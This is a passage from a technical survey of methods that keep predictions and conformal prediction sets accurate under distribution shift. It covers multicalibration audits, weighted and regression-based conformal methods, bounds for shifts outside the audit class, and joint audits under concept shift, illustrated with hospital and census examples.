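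BatchMVP stops when, in every group, the average squared coverage error over the threshold values is at most ε divided by the group's share of the population. For a combination of group and threshold with population share π, this limits the coverage error to √(ε/π). With ε = 0.0001, the limit is 2 percentage points for a combination that makes up 25% of the population and 10 points for one that makes up 1%.

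The proof that the algorithm terminates is similar to MCBoost's, except that it shows pinball loss falls in every round. It also needs a bound ρ on how densely the scores can cluster, because moving a threshold past a dense cluster changes coverage a lot and the loss very little. The maximum number of rounds guaranteed by the proof grows with ρ³/ε², which means billions of rounds for ε = 0.0001. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm needed about 46 rounds on synthetic data and 11 on Californian census records.

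### Adding the new patient to the regression

With a finite sample, minimising the pinball loss gives too little coverage for new patients, because the thresholds fit the calibration records too closely. Suppose the groups do not overlap and one of them has 11 calibration records. The loss is smallest when the threshold is the 10th smallest score, and a new score from this group is at or below it with probability only 10/12, or 83%. Gibbs and colleagues found clear undercoverage in simulations when the number of parameters was 5% to 10% of the number of calibration records.

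Split conformal prediction avoids this by treating the new patient as one of n + 1 records. Gibbs and colleagues show that split conformal prediction is a special case of quantile regression in which the only feature is a constant, and they extend it to any linear class F with d features. To decide whether an outcome y belongs in the new patient's set, their method does the following.

1. Compute the score S = s(x, y) that the patient would have if y were the outcome.
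2. Fit a threshold function g from F by minimising the pinball loss over the n calibration records and the new patient together, with S as the patient's score.
3. Include y if S is at most g(x).

In the group with 11 records, this raises the threshold to the 11th smallest score and the coverage to 11/12, or 92%.

The proof starts from the slope of the loss. Consider the fit in which S is the patient's true score, and assume for now that no score lies exactly on the fitted function. Changing g by a small multiple of any f in F cannot lower the loss, so

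1/(n + 1) · Σᵢ f(Xᵢ) · (1{Sᵢ ≤ g(Xᵢ)} − (1 − α)) = 0

where the sum runs over all n + 1 records. The regression treats the new patient like everybody else. If all the records come from the source, each term in the sum therefore has the same expected value. These values add up to zero, so each of them is zero, including the one for the new patient. The patient's set contains the true outcome exactly when the true score is at most g(x), so the last term is the coverage condition for f.

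A regression with d features usually passes exactly through some of the scores, where the slope of the loss can take any value between −(1 − α) and α. The method counts these records as covered, which amounts to using the highest value, α. If f is never negative, this can only increase the sum, so the expected coverage error, weighted by f, is at least zero. With continuously distributed scores, at most d records lie on the fitted function, so this error is at most d/(n + 1) times the expected maximum of f over the n + 1 records.

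This gives Theorem 2 of the paper. In every target whose density ratio belongs to F, coverage is at least 1 − α, for any distribution of the outcomes. If the scores are continuous, then for every f in F

| E[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] | ≤ d/(n + 1) · E[ maxᵢ |f(Xᵢ)| ]

Here X and Y belong to a new patient from the source, and the expectation also averages over the calibration sample. The lower bound is stronger than separate "at least" guarantees for each group, because the proof applies to f directly, even when some of its coefficients are negative. If the groups are the whole population and the old, F also contains the indicator of the young, which equals the first indicator minus the second, so the method cannot leave the young with 80% coverage.

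If F consists of combinations of |G| group indicators, coverage in a group G is between 1 − α and

1 − α + |G| / ((n + 1) · P(G))

With 20 groups and 20,000 calibration records, coverage in a group that makes up 5% of the population can exceed 90% by at most about 2 percentage points. The bound is looser for a target with large density ratios, and if w reaches 50, the same regression could produce an excess of up to 5 percentage points. In a simulation with overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) found that coverage in each group was accurate with this method and less accurate with split conformal prediction.

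Gibbs and colleagues prove that a variant of the method, based on the dual form of the regression, accepts all scores up to some cutoff and rejects all higher ones. A computer can find the cutoff by binary search or, faster, by updating one regression on the calibration set. This avoids fitting a new regression for every possible outcome, which would be impractical. Using a random rule to accept or reject scores that lie exactly on the fitted function reduces coverage to exactly 1 − α for all of F.

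BatchGCP produces a fixed threshold function that any hospital can apply. Gibbs and colleagues' method is harder for a research group to share because it has to update the regression for every new patient. A hospital using it needs either the features and scores of the calibration records or a service that computes the sets for it.

### Average coverage and the sample actually drawn

The coverage guarantees for split conformal prediction and for Gibbs and colleagues' method are averages over calibration samples. With 99 calibration records, split conformal prediction has 90% coverage on average, but coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points and is below 87% in roughly one sample in six. These differences would average out if many hospitals calibrated their own prediction sets, but not if one research group published thresholds for everybody, because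 every patient's coverage would then depend on the same calibration sample.

Jung and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds with high probability for the sample actually drawn. For BatchGCP, the bound on a group's coverage error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of records, and its constants are large. With 20 groups, 20,000 records and a group that makes up 5% of the population, the bound at 95% confidence is above 5, even with the most favourable values for the other constants. Coverage error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless at this sample size.

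Later work shows that the method performs much better than this bound guarantees. In *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, Duchi (2025) proves that quantile regression on held-out data is minimax optimal, meaning no other method has a better worst-case guarantee of this kind. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also uses quantile regression over group functions. Its error for the sample drawn shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the average number of records per group, which matches the optimal rate. It also allows fractional membership, so a person can count as a 70% member of a group.

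A group that makes up 5% of 20,000 records has 1,000 records. If the analyst calibrated on that group alone, its coverage would vary by about one percentage point between samples. Errors can differ from this when groups overlap, because their thresholds depend on each other, but one point is a more realistic guide than the bound for BatchGCP.

### Weighting by one known ratio

An analyst who cares about a single target and knows its density ratio does not need a class of shifts. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, keep the scores of split conformal prediction but weight them by the ratio. For a new patient with features x, the threshold is the smallest t for which

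Σ w(Xᵢ) over the records with Sᵢ ≤ t ≥ (1 − α) · ( Σ w(Xᵢ) over all n records + w(x) )

The proof resembles the one about ranks. Suppose someone sees the n + 1 records, n from the source and one from the target, without knowing which is which. If the populations were the same, each record would be equally likely to be the new patient's. Under covariate shift, the probability for each record is proportional to its density ratio. The new score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores with these probabilities, so it is at or below their weighted 90% quantile with probability at least 90%. The ratio need only be known up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels.

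The new patient's weight is on the right side because the patient's score is unknown and might be larger than all the others. If there are 1,000 calibration records with an average weight of 1, a patient with w(x) above about 111 gets an unlimited set. This is appropriate because the source contains almost nobody like this patient.

Large weights also make coverage vary more between samples. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this with the *effective sample size*,

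(Σ w(Xᵢ))² / Σ w(Xᵢ)²

If a group makes up 1% of the source and half of the target, 1,000 weighted records have an effective sample size of only about 40. In a test on measurements of aircraft wing noise, with a shift created by resampling, ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the target outcomes and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. The coverage of the weighted intervals varied more than that of ordinary intervals without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size explained the whole difference.

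In practice the analyst has to estimate the ratio. Bhattacharyya and Barber quote a bound by Lei and Candès on the damage. If the true ratio w and the estimate ŵ both average 1 over the source, coverage is at least

1 − α − Eₛ|ŵ(X) − w(X)| / 2

An average distance of 0.1 can therefore cost up to five percentage points of coverage.

Weighting guarantees coverage only on average over the target, so coverage may still be too low in some groups. This weaker guarantee has an advantage when groups are small. Bhattacharyya and Barber give the example of a study that samples pupils at random within each school, but some schools are more willing to take part than others. The density ratio then depends only on the school. With five pupils per school, calibrating each school separately would give everybody an unlimited set. Bhattacharyya and Barber instead pool the scores from all the schools, weight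 each school by its share of the target, and use one threshold. They prove that this loses little coverage if there are many schools, even when each has few pupils.

### Unlabelled target data without an estimated ratio

A density ratio is hard to estimate for data with many features, such as images. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, use unlabelled target records without estimating the ratio as a separate step. Their method fits a threshold function h from a linear class, together with a number β, by minimising

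Eₛ[ pinball loss of h(X) ] + λ · ( Eₛ[β²h(X)²] − 2 · Eₜ[βh(X)] )

where λ sets the strength of the second term. All these averages can be estimated from data, and only the pinball loss needs source outcomes. The expression in brackets is the one that Chernozhukov and colleagues minimise to estimate weights, with βh as the estimate, so it is smallest when βh equals the density ratio w.

Pulling a threshold towards a density ratio seems odd, since a patient who is common in the target does not necessarily need a wide set. The reason for it appears in the conditions for a minimum. Suppose that w belongs to the class. Since changing h in the direction of w cannot lower the objective,

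(target coverage) − (1 − α) = 2λβ · Eₛ[ w · (w − βh) ]

Changing β cannot lower it either, which gives Eₛ[h · (w − βh)] = 0. Multiplying this by β and subtracting it inside the average on the right leaves

(target coverage) − (1 − α) = 2λβ · Eₛ[ (w − βh)² ]

The right side cannot be negative, because β is positive whenever the average threshold in the target is positive. With unlimited data, the extra term can therefore raise coverage in the target but cannot lower it. An ordinary ridge penalty, λ · Eₛ[h²], would lower coverage in the target by 2λ times the average threshold there.

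With unlimited data and w in the class, λ = 0 would be enough, since plain quantile regression already gives correct coverage for every ratio in the class. The extra term helps when the class has many features and outcomes are scarce, because plain quantile regression then overfits. Joshi and colleagues find that λ should increase with the amount of unlabelled data and decrease with the amount of labelled data. They prove that, with high probability over the samples drawn, coverage in the target is close to 1 − α. If w is in the class, the error in this guarantee vanishes as the samples grow.

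They tested the method on microscope images of cells from different laboratory experiments, where the task is to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells received. Each of 14 experiments served in turn as the target. The method's coverage differed from the intended 90% by 1.56 percentage points on average, compared with 4.03 points for conformal prediction weighted by an estimated ratio and 5.36 points for split conformal prediction. Its prediction sets were about as large as those of the other methods.

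The guarantee again concerns only average coverage in one target. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a similar method could ensure coverage in each group of the target without estimating the ratio. With unlimited data, quantile regression would achieve this if its class contained the product of w and each group's indicator, but an analyst who does not know w cannot add those products to the class.

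## What is lost when the shift lies outside the class

The guarantees so far assume that the audit class contains the target's density ratio, or something close to it. Nobody can ensure this for a target that is unknown during training. If the class misses part of the ratio, the error on the target depends on how large that part is and whether it is correlated with the predictor's mistakes.

### The unaudited part of the ratio

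Let w be the density ratio and c a function that passed the audit. The proof for averages split the target error into two terms:

Eₜ[Y] − Eₜ[p(X)] = Eₛ[ c(X) · (Y − p(X)) ] + Eₛ[ (w(X) − c(X)) · (Y − p(X)) ]

The audit limits the first term to α but does not limit the second. The additive fit to the four cells shows how the second term can produce an error on its own. Suppose a target population is half young city residents and half old rural residents. The true average is (0.10 + 0.90)/2 = 0.50, but the average prediction is (0.05 + 0.85)/2 = 0.45.

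| Cell | Density ratio w | Closest additive function c | w − c | Truth minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, city | 2 | 1 | +1 | +0.05 |
| Young, rural | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Old, city | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Old, rural | 2 | 1 | +1 | +0.05 |

The first term is zero because the additive fit has the correct average in the source. In the second term, w − c and the error have the same sign in every cell, so their average product is 0.05, which is the whole error.

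An analyst could easily miss this shift. Half of the people in the target are old and half live in rural areas, as in the source, so comparing the two populations by age and by place separately would show no difference. Logistic regression on age and place would give everyone a weight of one, so IPSW would also estimate 0.45. The agreement between the two methods would be misleading, since both ignore the interaction between age and place.

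The proof for averages bounded the second term by Eₛ|w − c|, which is 1 here and therefore useless. Since w − c depends only on the features, one can replace Y by its conditional mean m(X). This gives two sharper bounds, the second of which is familiar from least squares:

| second term | ≤ Eₛ|w − c| · max|m − p|

| second term | ≤ √Eₛ[(w − c)²] · √Eₛ[(m − p)²]

Both bounds give exactly 0.05 in this example. The first is better if the ratio has a few very large values, and the second if the predictor is badly wrong about a few people. The analyst doesn't know m, but can replace Eₛ[(m − p)²] with the squared error in the source, Eₛ[(Y − p)²]. That error also includes the randomness of the outcomes, which raises the second bound from 0.05 to 0.40 for yes-or-no outcomes in the four cells.

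The second bound can be nearly tight for more extreme shifts too. Suppose a predictor has a root-mean-square error of 0.05 but errs only on a group that makes up 1% of the source. Its estimate for a target consisting only of that group can be off by 0.5, and the bound, with c = 1, is 0.497 plus the small error the audit allows.

Ye and Li also prove a bound in squared distance, which keeps the comparison with IPSW. If a candidate ratio ŵ belongs to the class, the target error is at most

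(IPSW error with ŵ) + M · √Eₛ[(w − ŵ)²] + α

where M is at least the root-mean-square size of both the predictions and the true means. Outcomes can therefore be unbounded, such as hospital costs. If M bounds the predictions and true means for everybody, the average distance Eₛ|w − ŵ| can replace the root-mean-square distance. In the example, with ŵ = 1, the IPSW error is 0.05 and M is about 0.54, which gives 0.59 + α. This is about twelve times the actual error because the proof bounds p and m separately, so a predictor gets no credit for being close to the truth.

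### Adding functions to the class

The obvious repair is to audit the old rural cell as well. If the class also contains the whole population, the old and the rural, every function of the four cells is now a combination of audited functions. The density ratio of the new target is

w = 2 − 2 · (old) − 2 · (rural) + 4 · (old and rural)

MCBoost might first raise the prediction for old rural people from 0.85 to 0.90, which moves the target estimate from 0.45 to 0.475. After this correction, the errors among the old and among rural people no longer cancel. Further rounds correct these errors. With unlimited data, the four predictions converge to the true means, giving the correct estimate of 0.50.

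With a nonzero tolerance, the guaranteed limit on the error depends on how the analyst adds the cell. The absolute values of the coefficients in the formula sum to 10, so α = 0.01 only guarantees an error below 0.10, twice the error the audit was supposed to remove. If the analyst also audits the young city cell directly, w can be written as 2 · (young city) + 2 · (old rural), which lowers the limit to 0.04. If the analyst can guess the ratio itself and audit that, the limit is 0.01.

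Auditing every possible function is not feasible. To pass all the audits with α = 0, p would have to equal m wherever the source has data, and no realistic sample is large enough to learn such a predictor without further assumptions. Twenty yes-or-no features divide a population into more than a million cells, and the 20,050 adults in NHANES could occupy at most 2% of them. From a cell with a single record, we learn only whether that one person died. About half of these records will be deaths if every cell has a risk of one half, or if half of the cells, in no recognisable pattern, have a risk of one and the rest a risk of zero. The records would look the same in both cases, but a prediction of 0.5 for everybody is correct in the first and off by 0.5 for everybody in the second.

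A restricted class can still protect against shifts it matches only roughly. Ye and Li simulated targets defined by curved boundaries and smooth weights in two features, without giving these shapes to the auditor. Auditors that fitted constants or linear functions helped little, while those that fitted decision trees reduced both the average error and the squared error much more. Trees can approximate a curved boundary with many small rectangles.

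### Features that the source lacks

The density ratio does not exist for features that occur only in the target. Let q be the share of the target with such features, and let w be the ratio for everybody else. Then

Eₜ[Y] − Eₜ[p(X)] = Eₛ[ w(X) · (Y − p(X)) ] + q · Eₜ[ Y − p(X) | X absent from the source ]

An analyst can learn nothing about the last term from source data without assuming that what holds for the observed features also holds for the missing ones.

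For example, if the old rural people are removed from the four-cell source, the additive fit matches the remaining three cells exactly, with predictions of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, and passes every possible audit with α = 0. It predicts 0.70 for old rural people because it adds the effects of age and place, but their true average is 0.90. If they make up 40% of the target and the other three cells make up 10%, 20% and 30%, the estimated target average is 0.50 and the true average is 0.58. Without the assumption of additive effects, the old rural average could be anything from 0 to 1, so the target average could be anything from 0.22 to 0.62.

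Unlabelled target records at least show how large q is. A hospital can then report an interval of width q, collect outcomes for the missing group, or look for a second source that includes these patients.

Ye and Li extend their bound to several sources by using a separate density ratio for each one and averaging the distance terms, weighted by each source's share of the data. Each ratio exists only if its source covers the target by itself. If one hospital treats only young people and another only old people, neither covers a target that includes both. It is then better to treat the pooled records as a single source, because the hospitals only need to cover the target together.

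Treating the pool as a single source also avoids a gap in the theorem. Ye and Li require the predictor to pass audits on the pooled data, but their bound uses a different audit function for each source. Errors that are positive in one hospital and negative in another could cancel in the pooled audit. An analyst who wants to use separate ratios therefore has to run the audits within each source.

### Large ratios

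Even if the density ratio is in the class, the protection may be weak. Let K be the root-mean-square size of the ratio over the source. MCBoost's error bound for functions in its span grows in proportion to K. If a group makes up 1% of the source and half of the target, K is about 5, so the bound is about five times as high as it would be without a shift.

The same quantity determines how reliable prediction sets are for the calibration sample actually drawn. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, analyses conformal prediction with known weights. The results assume that every feature value in the target also occurs in the source. With m calibration records and a permitted share of misses α, the actual share of misses has a standard deviation, in large samples, of about √(V/m), where

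V = α²K² + (1 − 2α) · Eₜ[ w(X) · 1{outcome missed} ]

The last average is largest when the sets mostly miss the people with the largest ratios. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, and the two populations are otherwise alike, so the ratio is about 21 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere. The table applies the formula with α = 0.05 and 10,000 calibration records.

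| Situation | V | Standard deviation of coverage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.048 | 0.22 |
| Example, misses unrelated to the subgroup | 0.057 | 0.24 |
| Example, sets miss the whole subgroup | 0.237 | 0.49 |
| Every ratio is either 0 or 21 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

Earlier bounds depended on the largest ratio, as if only one record in 21 counted. Pournaderi shows that these bounds are far too pessimistic when large ratios affect only a small part of the target. In the worst case, V depends on the average ratio among the 5% of the target with the largest ratios. In the example, that average is 5.2.

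If coverage falls short by more than γ, the threshold must lie below a certain fixed quantile of the target's scores. This can only happen if a sum over the calibration records exceeds its expected value by a corresponding amount. A single standard inequality for sums bounds the probability of this, so the proof doesn't need to consider all possible thresholds at once.

An analyst can use the result to choose a safety margin. In the example, aiming for about 96.2% coverage instead of 95% ensures at least 95% in 19 out of 20 calibration samples. If every ratio were 0 or 21, the analyst would have to aim for about 97.5%.

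Part of this cost is unavoidable. Pournaderi proves that for every shift and every rule that sets a common threshold for the scores, some distribution of the scores makes coverage wrong by at least

√(K²α(1 − α)/m) / (4√2)

with probability at least one quarter, provided that m is large enough. For this purpose m records are worth about m/K², which in large samples is the effective sample size that Tibshirani and colleagues used. Whether a better method could avoid the additional cost when misses concentrate in the high-ratio group is an open question.

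Clipping the ratio, which means replacing every value above a limit with the limit, reduces the largest weights but deliberately moves part of the shift outside the class. In Pournaderi's example, clipping at 10 cuts the largest weight by about half and leaves out 11 × 0.0005, or 0.55%, of the total weight. If outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, the bias in an estimated target average is then at most 0.55 percentage points.

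### Coverage for every patient

Protecting prediction sets against every possible shift would require 90% coverage at each x. Hore and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, note that this is impossible without assumptions about the data if no single feature value has positive probability. They credit the proof to Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014). The only exceptions are trivial, such as a set that contains every possible outcome.

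A sample can miss a small region completely. Suppose a method uses 1,000 records, and the probability that a patient's features fall in a certain region is one in a million. With a probability of 99.9%, none of the records comes from that region. Changing the outcomes there in any way, for example so that every patient stays 400 days, would therefore almost always leave the data and the method's sets the same. But if the method guarantees 90% coverage for every distribution, those sets must contain 400 days about 90% of the time. The same argument applies to any other outcome, so the sets must be practically unlimited.

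The argument fails if the features take only a few values, as in the four cells, because each value can occur many times in the sample. With continuous features, one can ask for coverage on average over a neighbourhood. In Hore and Barber's example, a method cannot promise 90% coverage for patients aged exactly 25.75 years, but it may be able to for any five-year age range. However, Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that this guarantee is also impossible if the collection of neighbourhoods has too large a VC dimension.

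Trying to solve this by giving more weight to calibration records from similar patients can make things worse. Hore and Barber cite results by Guan showing that even average coverage can end up far above or far below the intended level. They add a random step to the weighting, which restores exact average coverage and makes coverage approximately right within sufficiently regular neighbourhoods and under sufficiently smooth shifts.

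### Estimating the coverage shortfall

Gibbs and colleagues accept that exact coverage is impossible for a very rich class and estimate how far coverage falls short under each shift. Their method for small classes fails when the class has more features than there are calibration records. Quantile regression can then pass through every score, including any score the analyst tries out for the new patient, so the prediction set includes every possible outcome.

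They avoid this by adding a penalty R(g) on the threshold function g to the average pinball loss. At the minimum, changing g slightly in the direction of a function f cannot lower the total. Since the slope of the pinball loss is the coverage error, it must balance the slope of the penalty. Their Theorem 3 states that in a target with density ratio f,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − E[ slope of R at g in the direction f ]

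A version that breaks ties at random turns this into an equality. With no penalty, the last term disappears and the formula reduces to the guarantee for small classes.

The formula can be computed exactly for the hospital-stay prediction sets. With additive thresholds, coverage was 94% in the young city and old rural cells and 86% in the other two. Suppose the threshold also includes a term θ · s(x), where s is +1 in the first two cells and −1 in the others, with a penalty of λθ². The target split between the young city and old rural cells has the ratio 1 + s, so its coverage is 0.90 − 2λθ. With λ = 0.05 and unlimited data, the best θ is −0.19, which gives 91.9% coverage in this target and 88.1% in a target made up of the other two cells. Both would be 90% with no penalty, but a very large penalty shrinks θ to zero and returns coverage to 94% and 86%.

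Gibbs and colleagues mostly use *kernel* classes. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two people's features are, for instance by exp(−4‖x − x′‖²), and the class consists of weighted sums of such functions and their limits. The threshold is the sum of a kernel part g_K, with penalty λ‖g_K‖², and an unpenalised linear function of a few chosen features. Shifts that depend linearly on those features therefore cause no loss of coverage.

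For a target concentrated around a person with features x, the shortfall has a simple form:

2λ · E[ g_K(x) ] / Eₛ[ K(x, X) ]

Coverage is too low where the kernel part raises the threshold and too high where it lowers the threshold, because the penalty keeps the kernel part from moving far enough in either direction. The analyst can estimate the shortfall from the fitted threshold alone, without any outcomes from the target. With d chosen features and n calibration records, the error of this estimate shrinks at the rate √(d · log n / n), even for the worst shift in a large family.

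They demonstrated the method on records of American communities, predicting violent crime rates from population size, unemployment, income, age and racial composition. They used 650 communities for calibration and left the racial shares unpenalised. Over 200 random splits of the data, coverage was close to the intended 90% when the data were reweighted by each racial share, while split conformal prediction achieved this only on average. The new method also improved coverage in the communities with the highest share of each racial group, although the class contained no indicators for these communities. For other features, estimated coverage was too low in older communities and too high in those with high incomes.

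A similar result holds without a kernel. If the penalty is λ times the steepest slope of the threshold function, the coverage shortfall is at most λ times the steepest slope of the density ratio. The sets therefore lose little coverage under a shift that changes gradually with age, but may lose a lot under one that begins abruptly at a certain age. With many features, the prediction sets can become much too large.

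Using any of these estimates requires knowing the target's density ratio. A research group can publish the expected shortfalls for different density ratios, but each hospital must work out the ratio for its own patients.

### A learner that can refuse

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, requires no density ratio, so the target may contain features that the source lacks. The setting is yes-or-no classification with labelled source records and unlabelled target records. Let h be the classifier to be evaluated, which may make random choices, and let f range over a class of candidate classifiers. The *shift multiaccuracy error* of h is

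S(h) = max over f of [ Pₜ(h ≠ f) − Pₛ(Y ≠ f) ]

If S(h) is small, h nearly agrees in the target with every candidate f that makes few errors in the source. With yes coded as +1 and no as −1, and without a shift, S(h) is half the largest average of f(X) · (Y − h(X)) over all candidates f, so it is an ordinary multiaccuracy error.

The bound on the target error follows in two steps. Let f be the candidate with the smallest sum of source error and target error, and call this sum the *joint error* J. Wherever h is wrong in the target, either f is wrong too or h disagrees with f. Therefore

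Pₜ(Y ≠ h) ≤ Pₜ(Y ≠ f) + Pₜ(h ≠ f) ≤ Pₜ(Y ≠ f) + Pₛ(Y ≠ f) + S(h) = J + S(h)

If h has a multiaccuracy error of at most α in the source, S(h) is at most α + D, where D is the *discrepancy*, the largest increase from source to target in the disagreement between h and any candidate. The target error is therefore at most α + D + J. Older bounds use the source error of h instead of α. If there is no shift and the best candidate is wrong 10% of the time, D is 0 and J is 20%. The older bound is then 30% for a classifier as accurate as that candidate, while the new bound is 20% for a multiaccurate classifier (α = 0).

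Suppose the source has no old rural people, but they make up 40% of the target. All young people have the outcome no, and all old city people have the outcome yes. The two candidates are a classifier that predicts yes for all old people and one that predicts yes only for old city people. Both are perfect in the source, but they disagree on 40% of the target, so choosing either one gives S(h) = 0.4. A classifier that tosses a coin for each old rural person disagrees with each candidate on 20% of the target, so it has S(h) = 0.2.

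Stavropoulos uses S(h) to define a learner that either rejects a target or returns a classifier with S(h) at most ε. The learner must accept if the features have the same distribution in both populations. One such learner first trains a multiaccurate classifier h on the source. It then multiplies h(X) by various products of features, compares the average of each result in the two populations, and rejects the target if any of these averages differ too much. The definition allows the learner to reject harmless shifts, so a learner can satisfy it and still rarely be useful.

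The computation can be slow. When the source features are normally distributed and each candidate divides the feature space with a flat boundary, the running time of known methods is roughly d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε², where d is the number of features. Stavropoulos proves that this power must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε for a broad class of algorithms that includes most standard techniques.

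An analyst can estimate S(h) and D from labelled source records and unlabelled target records, but not J, which depends on outcomes in the target. In the example, J is 0.2 if half of the old rural people have the outcome yes, and zero if all of them do. Stavropoulos also proves that S(h) equals the largest possible gap between the target error and J over all ways of assigning outcomes to the target, so no bound of this form can do better without more information. Under covariate shift with full overlap and a known density ratio, an analyst could calculate J by reweighting the source outcomes, but checking that the shift is only a covariate shift requires outcomes from the target. If the features have the same distribution in both populations, the learner has to accept, even if every outcome in the target has reversed.

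## When the relation between features and outcome changes

Under *concept shift*, people with the same recorded features have different outcomes in source and target, for example because one population has a better treatment.

Suppose the target is identical to the source in the four-cell example, with a quarter of the people in each cell, except that a treatment has lowered the risk of old rural people from 0.90 to 0.70. The density ratio of the features is then 1 everywhere. A predictor m equal to the true source means passes every audit, since Eₛ[c(X) · (Y − m(X))] is zero for every function c. But its average prediction in the target is 0.45, and the true average is 0.40.

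The general formula shows why no function of X alone can help. With mₜ(x) for the average outcome given x in the target,

Eₜ[Y] − Eₜ[p(X)] = Eₛ[ w(X) · (Y − p(X)) ] + Eₜ[ mₜ(X) − m(X) ]

An audit limits the first term on the right. The second term does not contain p, so it stays the same however well p performs in the source.

### Audit functions that include the outcome

Wu and colleagues let the audit functions depend on the outcome as well as the features. The *joint density ratio* w(x, y) is how many times more common the combination of features x and outcome y is in the target than in the source. In the treatment example, it is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, for old rural people with the outcome, 0.3/0.1 = 3 for those without it, and 1 for everybody else. The reweighting identity then holds without the assumption of covariate shift:

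Eₜ[ (Y − v) · 1{p(X) = v} ] = Eₛ[ w(X, Y) · (Y − v) · 1{p(X) = v} ]

It requires only that every combination of features and outcome in the target also occurs in the source. For the predictor above, the right side is −0.05 at level 0.90 and zero at the other levels, so this audit detects the whole error.

Suppose the audit class H contains the joint ratio of every target in some set, and that for every h in H

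Σᵥ Pₛ(p = v) · ( Eₛ[ h(X, Y) · (Y − v) | p(X) = v ] )² ≤ α

Then in each of these targets, and for every relabelling g of the predictor's outputs,

Eₜ[ (Y − p)² ] ≤ Eₜ[ (Y − g(p))² ] + 2√α

As in the proof for covariate shift, the audit limits the calibration error in the target to √α, and a predictor with a small calibration error gains little from relabelling. With α = 0.0001, no relabelling can lower the squared error by more than 0.02.

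### Invariant predictors

This guarantee is useful if part of the relation between features and outcome is stable. Suppose a hospital predicts a disease from a patient's age and ward (A or B). Half the patients are young, with a risk of 0.2, and half are old, with a risk of 0.6. The hospital puts 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of the others in ward A, regardless of age. In the target hospital, these two percentages are reversed.

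| Patients | Risk in the source | Risk in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Young, ward A | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Young, ward B | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Old, ward A | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Old, ward B | 0.27 | 0.86 |

The best predictor for the source uses both features. Its squared error is 0.137 in the source but 0.405 in the target, worse than predicting 0.5 for everybody. A predictor that uses only age has a squared error of 0.20 in both hospitals. It also passes the joint audit, because reweighting by the joint ratio leaves the risk at each level of its prediction unchanged. The ratio is 4 or 0.25 depending on ward and disease, but it averages 1 within each combination of age and disease status.

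Machine-learning researchers call such a predictor *invariant*. Let Φ(x) be a summary of the features, such as age alone, and suppose the source combines data from several *environments*, such as hospitals. A predictor based on Φ is invariant if no other function of Φ has a lower squared error in any environment. Invariant risk minimisation, a method from 2019, searches for a summary that allows an invariant predictor. The hope is that this summary will consist of the causes of the outcome.

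*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, 2021) links this idea to calibration by showing that, under certain conditions, a model calibrated in several domains at once is free of spurious correlations. Wu and colleagues prove that invariance is equivalent to passing a joint audit on the pooled data, with each environment's ratio to the pool as an audit function. If p passes with tolerance α and gives different predictions for different values of Φ, it is invariant to within 2√α. Conversely, a predictor invariant to within α passes the audit with tolerance √α/D, where D is the smallest environment's share of the pool. This second bound is loose. With ten hospitals of equal size and α = 0.0001, it is 0.1.

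An invariant predictor can be much less accurate than the best predictor for each target. The best predictor for the hospital with swapped wards has a squared error of 0.137, compared with 0.20 for the age-only predictor. No single predictor can reach 0.137 in both hospitals, because patients with the same features need different predictions in the two hospitals. Predicting the overall rate of 0.4 for everybody is also invariant. That predictor is calibrated in both hospitals but has a squared error of 0.24.

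### Which joint audits a predictor can pass

When the audit functions depend only on the features, the true mean passes every audit, so the analyst can make the class as rich as the data allow. Joint functions can impose too strict a requirement. For example, with a yes-or-no outcome, h(x, y) = y is proportional to the density ratio of a target in which everybody has the outcome. The only correct prediction in that target is 1 for everybody, which passes the audit but is useless in the source.

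If the analyst also audits the constant function 1, which requires calibration in the source, usually no predictor passes. Calibration means that E[Y | p] = p, and passing the audit for y means that E[Y² | p] = p · E[Y | p]. Together these give

E[Y² | p] = ( E[Y | p] )²

so the outcome would have to be the same for everybody with the same prediction. This is impossible if the outcomes are noisy.

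The treatment example has the same problem. The features have the same distribution in both populations, so every predictor has the same average prediction in both. The average outcomes are 0.45 and 0.40, so no predictor can be calibrated in both.

Wu and colleagues show that a predictor p that is calibrated in the source can pass exactly those functions h(x, y) that are uncorrelated with the outcome at every level of p. These functions form a linear space because their weighted sums have the same property. The *spanning-set theorem* states that this space consists of all weighted sums of the density ratios of populations in which no relabelling improves p. The theorem assumes continuous functions and densities on a bounded range. The main step of the proof is to turn h into a density ratio by adding a large enough constant and rescaling.

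Because of this linearity, a few environments can protect against targets unlike any of them. Suppose the source pools the first hospital with another that puts 60% of patients with the disease and 40% of the others in ward A. If w₁ and w₂ are the joint ratios of these two hospitals to the pool, the hospital with swapped wards has the ratio 3w₂ − 2w₁. For example, the fraction of its patients with the disease who are in ward A is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.2. A predictor that passes both audits exactly is therefore calibrated at the swapped hospital, even though most patients with the disease were in ward A at both training hospitals. With a nonzero tolerance, the coefficients loosen the guarantee from 2√α to 10√α.

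### Accuracy against invariance

The choice of Φ determines how much accuracy the analyst gives up. Wu and colleagues consider the audit functions that the best Φ-based predictor can pass, and split them into two sets. The first set contains functions of Φ and the outcome. Any predictor that passes these is at least as accurate in the source as the best Φ-based predictor. The second set contains functions that describe shifts in the remaining features, given Φ and the outcome. Any predictor that passes these is invariant across all environments with the same joint distribution of Φ and the outcome.

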